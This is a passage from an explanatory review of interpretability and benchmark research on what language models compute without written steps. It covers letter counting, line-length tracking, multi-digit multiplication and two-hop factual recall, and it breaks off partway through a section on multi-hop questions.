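| Fine-tuned on "a" | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on "m" | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

The tokenizer and the number of layers stayed the same, so neither prevents nearly perfect counting on words like these. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many "r"s each token contains. The model also improved on "m" after training on "r", which suggests that it learned something more general as well, though this did not carry over to "a".

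Xu and Ma rejected the idea that models lack training on letters, because models could still judge whether a film review was positive when it was split into single letters. This shows that models can read separated letters, but it is little evidence of whether they have learned to count them. Xu and Ma's own fine-tuning raised Llama 3's accuracy at counting letters from 34.6 to 70.4 percent, but their training answers included written reasoning, so the gain may not apply when a model answers immediately.

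Rabe and colleagues mixed a code for each token's spelling into the vector that represents the token. They compared two models of about 800 million parameters trained on the same data, one with the code and one without. The code raised letter-counting accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 percent. A lack of spelling information was therefore part of the problem, but the model with the code still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong.

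These results suggest that models miscount letters because of their training rather than a limit on what a single pass can compute. Tokenization hides the letters, and predicting ordinary text rarely requires counting them. Most of the scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are out of date.

### A count that does not reach the answer

These experiments compared models' inputs with their answers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the count inside the network. They studied twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2. Six were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other six had further training to follow instructions.

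A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model's answer was its most likely next token, which takes a single forward pass to produce. The 10,000 prompts were split evenly among the correct answers 1, 2 and 3. Base models scored about 33 percent, the same as guessing. Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time, and Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Instruction-tuned models reached about 40 percent, most of them by switching between "1" and "2". Uzan and Pinter's weakest model scored 62 percent. Balancing the prompts probably explains much of the difference, because "1" is often correct for ordinary words.

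Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the count from the residual stream, with a separate probe for each letter and layer. They used up to 1,000 words for each possible count, and no word or token appeared in both the training and the test data. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on where they looked:

| Position | Quantity to predict | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | Count within that token | Over 90% in the early layers |
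| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Over 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Under 80% at every layer |

Probes for the letter count at the word's last token exceeded 80 percent accuracy in most layers of all the models. They worked even on prompts that the model answered incorrectly. Datta and colleagues concluded that the models compute the count but fail to use it.

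To find where the correct answer gets lost, they applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts a model had answered incorrectly. At each depth, they subtracted the probability of the correct number from the probability of the number the model eventually gave. This gap widened mostly at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points to the gap, attention in the last layer added 9, and the last MLP added 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all the widening came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. They describe these parts as a "negative circuit" that suppresses the correct answer.

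They also used activation patching. One pair of prompts asks for the number of "a"s in "apple" and in "ada", where the answers are 1 and 2. They ran the "ada" prompt, replaced one activation with its counterpart from the "apple" run, and measured how far the model moved back towards 1. If Δ is the score of the "apple" answer minus the average score of the two other numbers, then

restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_ada) / (Δ_apple − Δ_ada)

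A share of 100 percent means the patch fully restored the preference for the "apple" answer, and a negative share means it weakened that preference. Information moved from the word and the letter to later positions in the middle and late layers. No attention layer stood out as the route, since restoration was mostly below 5 percent and scattered over many layers. One head in Qwen2.5-3B, which Datta and colleagues place in the last layer, had a negative share of 10 to 15 percent. They cite it as further evidence of suppression.

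### Testing the suppression account

A probe can predict how many times a letter appears in a word even if the model's activations don't encode that count. Words with three "e"s tend to be long, so a probe that picks up only word length will beat chance, even on new words. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks with scrambled labels. They argue that memorising the training words cannot help a probe on words it was not trained on. This rules out memorisation, but the probe could still be relying on word length.

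In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such shortcuts matter. They probed 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and compared each probe with predictors that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. On the original counting task, the probes beat these predictors in only 2 of the 16 models. For that task, the team had sampled words by their true count, as Datta and colleagues did, and length alone predicted 44 percent of the answers.

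Even with the words matched for length, the letter in the question still partly predicted the answer, because about half of the items with a count of three asked about "e". The number of repeated letters in the word was an even better predictor. Acharya and colleagues built a new set without these shortcuts, and the probes then beat the simple predictors in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points.

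So the models contain some information about the count, but probably less than the raw probe accuracies suggest. Each of Datta and colleagues' probes dealt with a single letter, so the letter in the question could not have helped them, but word length could have. About half of the signal that Acharya and colleagues found remained when the prompt did not ask for a count. Their probes were also 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers. But a probe learns from hundreds of labelled examples and the models had seen three, so this gap does not mean that the models knew the answer when only the probe was right.

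Even if a model really counts the letters, it may not use the count to produce its answer. The patching experiments do not settle this, because an activation from the "apple" run also carries other information about the word. Datta and colleagues also kept only prompts where the model already leaned towards the correct answer. For a model that nearly always answers "1", the correct answer to most of these prompts is probably 1, so they are poor examples of the failure.

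The evidence for suppression has a similar weakness. When a model answers wrongly, the number it gave is by definition more probable than the correct one at the end of the network. In early layers, the logit lens usually gives both numbers a probability near zero, so the gap has to widen somewhere, whether or not the correct number was ever ahead. The curve would look much the same if the last layers added a learned preference for "1". Datta and colleagues themselves suspect that Qwen's tendency to answer "1" comes from ordinary text, where a letter mostly occurs once in a word.

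One way to tell the two accounts apart is to disable the late components and see whether the model then gives the correct count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports such a test on small Llama models that had to count copies of a repeated token. A single MLP block, 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network, wrote the same wrong number however long the list was. Disabling a block changed the wrong answer but never produced the right one. This looks more like a fixed default than a mechanism that detects and suppresses the right answer. The default was partly spread over several blocks, however, so removing one may not have been enough to reveal a correct count.

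Datta and colleagues also call the failure structural, because models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern as smaller ones. The fine-tuning of GPT-4o is evidence that the failure is not a permanent feature of transformers.

### Counting characters in a line

Language models can count characters in one forward pass when the task is common in their training text. Many documents wrap their lines at a fixed width, so a model has to track the length of the current line to predict where it will break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

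One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters and ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it, that would make 51 characters, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the word is "tin", which fits. The model works this out in four steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
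2. It estimates the permitted width from earlier lines.
3. Attention heads compare the two numbers to estimate how much room is left.
4. The model compares the remaining room with the length of the word it is about to write.

When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line. A linear probe after the first layer explained 98.5 percent of the variation in the character count. As the count rises, the activations trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and nearly all of the curve fits within six dimensions of the residual stream.

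Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count, which the letter-counting study did not. Removing the dimensions that contain the curve harmed predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. In the aluminium example, they also replaced the activations for 42 characters with average activations for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism, which they compare to visual illusions.

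Adding up token lengths is the same kind of computation as adding up the "r"s in "st", "raw" and "berry". Both require the model to have learned a number for each token. But a token has only one length, while its letter count depends on which letter the question names. Small errors also matter less in line breaking. A second type of probe was typically off by about 5 characters, an error far too large for counting the "r"s in "strawberry". Practice probably matters most, since every wrapped document trains a model to track line length. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism was so clear because the model does this task well.

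### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Writing out steps had nearly solved letter counting in ordinary words by late 2024. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o was right 82.4 percent of the time with no constraint on how it answered, and close to 100 percent of the time when they told it to reason first.

Rabe and colleagues collected examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answered the standard "strawberry" question correctly but made mistakes on misspelled or invented variants of the word. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often such errors happen.

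*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, some of them with reasoning both on and off. The models had to count all the characters in a string, not the occurrences of one letter. They could do much of this without writing out steps. With four solved examples in the prompt and reasoning off, Qwen3.5 scored 69.8 percent at 2 billion parameters, 88.0 percent at 9 billion and 95.8 percent at 27 billion.

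Words that span many tokens remained difficult. Without examples in the prompt and with reasoning off, accuracy fell from 97.7 percent for English words of one token to 46.2 percent for words of six or more. With reasoning on, it fell from 100 to 75 percent. These differences cannot be attributed entirely to token count or reasoning, because words with more tokens also tend to be longer and the results with reasoning on and off did not come from exactly the same models.

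A better test of tokenization in *SyntaxBench* compares English words with random strings of the same lengths. Random strings break into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference, apparently because more of their letters were visible.

Reasoning did not always help. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2 percent of the time without reasoning and 88.6 percent with it. In the hardest task, models had to extract the characters between two given positions in a long text. With four examples, the best model succeeded in under 7 percent of cases.

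Models also struggle to count whole items in long inputs. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to count the records in a long text that belonged to a category such as cities or flowers. Reasoning raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 32 to 96 percent, but a Gemma model's only from 30 to 62 percent. The Gemma model generally became less accurate as the true count grew.

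Models can also make errors when spelling out the word. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces a reasoning trace in which a model first writes that "strawberry" has eight letters, then spells it "s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r" and counts nine. It later lists all ten letters correctly but keeps returning to eight.

A model can also tally the letters correctly and still give the wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a model that worked through the "strawberry" question in written traces of increasing length. Its final answer was 3 in the shorter traces but not in the longer ones. At one length it answered 6, the number of "r"s in the entire trace, and at another it answered 8, the number in a recent part of the trace.

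## Multi-digit multiplication

Multiplying two long numbers requires a model to compute a separate sum for each digit of the answer, rather than the single sum needed to count letters, and to add the carry from each sum to the next. Small transformers can learn to do this without writing out the partial products, but they rarely learn it when trained in the usual way.

### Columns and carries

Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compute the answer's digit cₖ as follows:

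sₖ = sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here sₖ is the column sum, ĉₖ is the running value and rₖ is the carry into the next column. The digit is the remainder of the running value after division by 10. The first column has no incoming carry. For 12 × 34, this gives:

| Column k | Column sum | Running value | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
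| 0 | 2×4 = 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 = 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From the bottom row up, the digits read 408. The same procedure for the earlier example, 4,387 × 2,956, takes eight columns:

| Column k | Products in the column | Column sum | Incoming carry | Running value | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 83 | 4 | 87 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 121 | 8 | 129 | 9 |
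| 3 | 4 | 125 | 12 | 137 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 63 | 13 | 76 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 42 | 7 | 49 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle columns contain the most products and receive the largest carries. Digits further left depend on even more products, because carries from every lower column can reach them, but a product's influence shrinks tenfold with each column it crosses. A rough estimate such as 4,400 × 3,000 is therefore enough to get the first digit, and the last digit needs only 7 × 6, but neither shortcut works for the middle digits.

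### Training with disappearing steps

Bai and colleagues compared two ways of training a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. Both models trained from scratch on the same 80,800 products of 4-digit numbers. The researchers wrote all numbers with the ones digit first, so the models produced the answer in the order people calculate it.

Bai and colleagues trained one model on only problems and answers, which they call standard fine-tuning. They trained the other with implicit chain-of-thought, a method Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, which starts from full written solutions. For 12 × 34, the solution is 48 + 360 (408), which contains the partial products 12 × 4 and 12 × 30 and their running sum. After each pass through the training data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the solutions, until only the problem and the answer remained.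 The model then had to do internally what it had previously written down.

The model trained this way solved all 1,000 test problems. The model with standard training solved about 1 percent or fewer, although it got roughly 81 percent of the individual digits right. Training it for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not help, and a model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

Much larger models may still learn the task more easily. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95 percent accuracy. They take this as a sign that scale doesn't solve the problem, but 95 percent is far above the 1 percent reached at smaller scale.

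### How the successful model multiplies

To find the hundreds digit, c₂, a model needs the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a carry that depends on a₁b₀, a₀b₁ and a₀b₀. The successful model collects them in two stages, which Bai and colleagues describe as caching and retrieving:

1. While the model reads the second number and writes the first digits of the answer, each attention head in the first layer attends to just two digits, usually one from each factor. At the position of b₂, for example, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂.
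2. The heads add what they have read to the residual stream at that position, where it remains available.
3. When the model is about to write c₂, heads in the second layer attend to the few earlier positions that hold the relevant pairs.
4. The last MLP converts the combined information into a digit.

A head that divides its attention between two digits produces a weighted average, αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are the vectors for the two digits. The stored average identifies the pair, so an MLP can compute the product from it. For example, 2 and 6 produce a different average from 3 and 4, even though both pairs multiply to 12.

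The model also represents digits in a convenient form. Bai and colleagues could largely reconstruct its vectors for the digits n = 0 to 9 from six functions, known as a Fourier basis:

1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ

The last function separates even digits from odd ones. The two with period 5 place the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another. Together, these three functions arrange the ten digits in a prism. Repeating functions suit this task because the last digit of a sum also repeats, starting again at 0 after 9. The six functions explained 99 percent of the variation in the final layer and about 84 percent in the vectors that enter the first layer. Six functions would explain more than half the variation in ten random values, so the 84 percent is weaker evidence than it appears. The model with standard training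 had no visible pattern of this kind in its final layer.

Two tests suggest that only the successful model combines the right digits. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed model, some digits that should have affected the middle digits of the answer did not. Linear probes also recovered the running value ĉₖ much more accurately from the successful model. The evidence for the caching scheme comes mainly from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems, which show where the heads attend but not how much each route contributes.

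### Why the middle digits stay unlearned

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction that most reduces the error at that moment. Bai and colleagues tracked the gradient separately for each digit of the answer. With standard training, the model quickly learned c₀, c₁ and c₇, and later c₂. After that, nearly all of the remaining error and gradient came from c₃ to c₆, but the error on these digits stopped falling. The model had reached a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters reduces the error much.

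A model may get stuck there because learning some of the products in a column barely improves its predictions until it learns the rest. In the thousands column of 4,387 × 2,956, the four products are 24, 15, 72 and 14, and the carry is 12. A model that has learned to include everything except the 72 gets 65 and writes 5 instead of 7. Without the missing product, the correct digit could be almost anything. Written steps avoid this problem because each partial product is a separate training target. Implicit chain-of-thought training starts with those targets and removes them only after the model has learned to compute them.

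To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues went back to training without written steps and added one new target. They attached a simple linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output the running value for each digit:

total loss = loss on the answer + λ × average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²

Here zₖ is the readout's output and λ is the weight of the extra term. This auxiliary loss raised the two-layer model's accuracy to 99 percent. The model learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. Its attention patterns resembled those of the implicit chain-of-thought model, but one head attended to all the necessary digits at once, so a two-layer model can do the task in more than one way.

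The architecture can therefore express 4-digit multiplication, which agrees with the theory for constant-depth circuits, but the model had failed to learn it before the fix. The fix relied on knowing the algorithm in advance, because the model received the running values that written steps would have helped it compute, though not the steps themselves.

### Changing the data instead

Other researchers got small models to multiply without supplying any intermediate values. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, began with a one-layer model and 5-digit numbers. With the ones digit first, it always got the ones digit right and got the leading digit right 99.5 percent of the time, but in the middle it was right only about 10 percent of the time, which is the rate for guessing. They then tried three changes:

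| Changes to the one-layer model | Products fully correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| More layers | 1.6 |
| More layers, ones digit first | 8.7 |
| More layers, more easy examples | 64.9 |
| All three | 99.9 |

In an easy example, only one digit of the second factor, such as the ones digit, can be nonzero. Each column then contains a single product, so the model can learn single products before it has to add several together. Accuracy also rose with depth when the ones digit came first, from 0 percent with one layer to 33.6 percent with two and 97.4 percent with four.

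Language models normally write the leading digit first. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, kept this order and trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of 4-digit numbers, without written steps. It reached 1 percent accuracy in the ordinary format, and 89, 80 and 78 percent in three runs with a space between all the digits. They trained the version without spaces only once, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. With written steps, the model reached 100 percent.

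The model predicts each digit from the position just before it. Satariyan and colleagues suspect that spaces help because they provide a position used only for predicting the next digit. Without a space, the same vector has to represent one digit and predict the next. The extra positions might also help by allowing more computation or by making the columns easier to line up. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

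In the model with spaces, the position before each digit represents the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. To test whether the model uses this representation, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems that had the same or nearly the same sum in column 3 but different carries, 5 and 10. They then copied the activation at that position from one problem to the other. Copying it after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to the one implied by the other carry in 84 percent of cases. Because the column sums matched, the patch may have transferred the running value ĉₖ instead of the carry alone. Most of the model's remaining errors were off by one, which would follow from a slight error in the carry.

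Success in these experiments depended on training order, digit order and spacing, and required no change to the transformer architecture. Large language models may fail for different reasons. The small models learned only one task, with numbers of a fixed length, while a large language model is trained on multiplication examples mixed in with trillions of other tokens and may receive several digits as one token.

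A model that has learned to multiply 4-digit numbers should not be expected to multiply longer ones. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2024) explains why addition is easier to extend. Each digit of a sum depends on the two digits above it and a carry from nearby, so the rule is nearly the same in every column. In multiplication, the number of digit products in a column changes with the column's position and the length of the factors.

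### Arithmetic in pretrained models

Research on how general-purpose language models calculate has mostly used small numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and three other models on problems where each number, including the answer, fits in one token, which for Llama 3 means numbers up to 1,000. They used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. These parts accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on problems it could solve, and only about 200 neurons were necessary in each of the middle and late MLP layers.

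Most of these neurons follow simple rules, or heuristics. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, while others respond to properties such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on the problems that type applied to. When the model made a mistake, enough rules usually applied, but they raised the score of the correct answer a little less than normal.

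Rules about the ranges and remainders of whole numbers seem unlikely to determine the middle digits of an eight-digit product. Nikankin and colleagues did not test such long numbers, and they caution that models with one token per digit may work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that pretrained models add and subtract digit by digit even when their tokens hold several digits, so a model's internal structure need not match its tokens.

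Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in three models that added numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number by its size and by its place on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a kind of helix. In GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine the two numbers' helices into the helix for their sum, much like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock. Later layers turn this helix into an answer.

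This account is weaker for multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activation for a number with the closest point on the fitted helix and measured how much the score of the correct answer recovered. For addition, the helix restored 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the original activation. For multiplying by 1.5, it restored 5.16 points, compared with 7.86 for the original activation. A general-purpose fit with the same number of dimensions restored more than the helix did, so the model must also be using something other than the helix.

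The two accounts are partly compatible, because a rule such as "the number is even" is also a pattern with period 2. This period also appears in the errors of some small models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open models on nearly 17,000 products without letting them write out steps. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for random errors. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one, and the model's wrong answers missed the true product by 1.1 percent on average. Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such tendency to get odd or even right, so the pattern may be specific to Qwen.

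### Accuracy by number of digits

Older results show how steeply accuracy can fall as numbers get longer. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 100 products of each size in their 2024 study. A later paper with the same first two authors, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, gives different figures for the same model:

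| Digits in each factor | GPT-4, 2024 paper (%) | GPT-4, 2026 paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 2 | 97 | 82 |
| 3 | 60 | 43 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The prompt asked for the answer and did not forbid written steps, so it is unclear whether the model used them. The decline is similar in both papers, but the individual percentages are not reliable.

By 2026, several models could multiply 4-digit numbers almost perfectly without written steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models 1,000 such problems, after ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the number:

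| Model | 4-digit products correct, no written steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5.2* | 33.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5 |

For the three models marked with an asterisk, the researchers could not write the start of the reply themselves. They discarded replies that contained reasoning, which may have left the easier problems and inflated the scores. The set-up also affected other models' scores. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3 percent through an outside provider but 90.6 percent when the researchers ran it themselves, and 0 percent when they left out the solved examples. Baherwani and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank models.

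They also state that most models solve over 90 percent of 3-digit problems and that frontier models cannot solve 5-digit problems without written steps, but they give no scores for either length. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5 percent on 4-digit problems, so a complete failure at five digits would be surprising. Small models still struggle with 3-digit problems. In Bolton and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5 percent of them and Gemma 4 E2B solved 2.6 percent.

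Models that are allowed to write out steps can multiply much longer numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested 67 models on seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to a pair of 9-digit numbers. In May 2025, no model solved the longest problem. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven right in each of five attempts. The improvement on the longest problem is uncertain, because the 2025 version compared answers with a product that the testing software had rounded, and may have marked correct answers as wrong. A model could also have memorised the product, since the factors were 987,654,321 and 123,456,789.

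Such accuracy can require a lot of text. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that frontier models without extended reasoning did very poorly at multiplication, while those with it used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

Tools remove the difficulty because the model only has to write a short program, and a computer does the arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, except Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. A correct product from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that the network itself can multiply, unless the tester knows the chatbot had no tools.

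### Errors in written multiplication

A model may be able to multiply by writing out the steps but not write them out by default. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of bare answers and worked solutions. When only 10 or 25 percent of the examples were worked solutions, the models got almost nothing right if they always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the share of correct answers in some runs was about the same as the share of worked solutions in the training data, as would be expected if the models were right whenever they wrote out the steps. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 percent.

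Even when a model writes out a full solution, it has to get some steps right without further working, and adding the partial products is often the hardest of these. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to multiply 62 by 79 using the school method. It correctly wrote the partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training with reinforcement learning, it got the sum right.

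Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, found the same weakness in six-layer models with about 10.6 million parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. For 983 × 43, one model split the problem into six smaller products and got all of them right:

36,000 + 2,700 + 3,200 + 240 + 120 + 9

The best model solved only 11.2 percent of 1,000 multiplication problems with factors of one to three digits. The models were nearly perfect at adding two numbers of up to three digits, but the prescribed format made them add all the partial products at once. In one case, a model wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

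Kasliwal attributes this to the models having only six layers. That is doubtful, since Bai and colleagues' two-layer model found the digits of a 4-digit product without writing down any partial products. The models may have had too little suitable practice with long sums. Kasliwal also trained each configuration only once and sampled every token according to its probability, so a single badly chosen token could spoil a long solution. Kasliwal suggests adding the products two at a time, starting with 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, but did not test this. It would turn the long sum into steps closer to those the models had mastered.

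## Two-hop factual recall

Counting letters and multiplying both start from information in the prompt, but the question about Tesla's age and the matching element requires a model to retrieve two facts from its parameters, one after the other. The best models of late 2025 and 2026 answer such questions correctly without written steps far more often than GPT-4 did. But this accuracy is hard to interpret, because a model can often give the right answer without combining the two facts.

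### Shortcuts

A model might answer "the United States" when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It may have combined two facts, that Johansson was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. It may also have seen Johansson's name next to "United States" many times in training, or it may favour the United States whenever a question asks for a country.

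Early studies mostly checked only that the model knew both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the usual measure, the "compositionality gap", to Press and colleagues (2023). It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it answers both single-hop questions correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that for 85 percent of Press and colleagues' questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a public training corpus.

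Yang and colleagues built a stricter dataset, SOCRATES. They generated about 100,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those whose subject and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' training data, which most developers do not publish.

They also gave each model the question with the subject left out. If the model answered correctly both with and without the subject, it might have been guessing, so they discarded that case. This is a cautious rule, since a model can know an answer that it could also have guessed. They also discarded replies that listed several answers or wrote out the bridge entity. Among the remaining questions where a model knew both facts, they measured how often it combined them correctly without written steps:

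| Model | Bridge entity is a country (%) | Bridge entity is a year (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

The overall figures are low mainly because 6,975 of the questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. With a different mix, the same models could have scored from 6 to 84 percent, so a single accuracy for two-hop recall means little unless we know the mix of question types. When models wrote out their steps, the type of bridge entity mattered much less, and GPT-4o got 92.8 percent right overall. When Yang and colleagues dropped their precautions against shortcuts, average accuracy without written steps roughly tripled.

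They suspect that countries are easier because facts about countries often appear together in training data, or already combined into one fact. Early layers may also link the name of a person or university to a country almost immediately, so the first hop would take very little computation.

Yang and colleagues could search the training text of one model, OLMo 7B, in training order. They found 110 questions where the model knew both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It combined the facts correctly for 13 of them, and for 12 of those it did so only after learning both facts. The subject and the answer had never appeared together in its training text. Ordinary pretraining can therefore produce real two-hop recall, though it rarely did in this small model.

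### Facts learned apart

Testing models on invented facts rules out shortcuts more reliably than filtering real facts does. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (*The Two-Hop Curse*, 2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. For example, a model might learn that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

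They made 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the skill. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and the models were tested on the two-hop questions for these chains. The models mostly answered correctly with written steps, but their accuracy was at chance without them. In the two open models, the right city was no more probable than a random answer from the test set, so there was no sign of even partial success.

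Llama 3 8B did answer some of the questions when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. But Balesni and colleagues point out that such a document mentions Russ and Showing together, so the model can learn to link them directly. The model also answered some questions when the facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten other chains.

The first version of the paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine separately learned facts without written steps. It also tested nine models of the time on real facts, and in more than half of the categories they got every question wrong.

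A later version added an experiment that changed this conclusion. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B one invented fact, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on pretraining for the other, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Averaged over 17 small datasets, the model recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. Without written steps, it correctly answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions, compared with the roughly 64 percent expected if it had combined the facts without error. Still, no training text could have linked the invented person to Odersky, so Balesni and colleagues treat the result as definitive evidence that models can do two-hop recall.

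Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a single real fact makes such a difference. They now warn that artificial experiments may miss abilities that models have, and that success on real facts may overstate those abilities. Their first result still holds for pairs of invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but it was weak evidence for a claim about language models in general.

### Two, three and four hops

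In early 2026, Greenblatt tested newer models on questions that connect unrelated facts through numbers. In one two-hop question, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. In a three-hop question, the model must name the flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.

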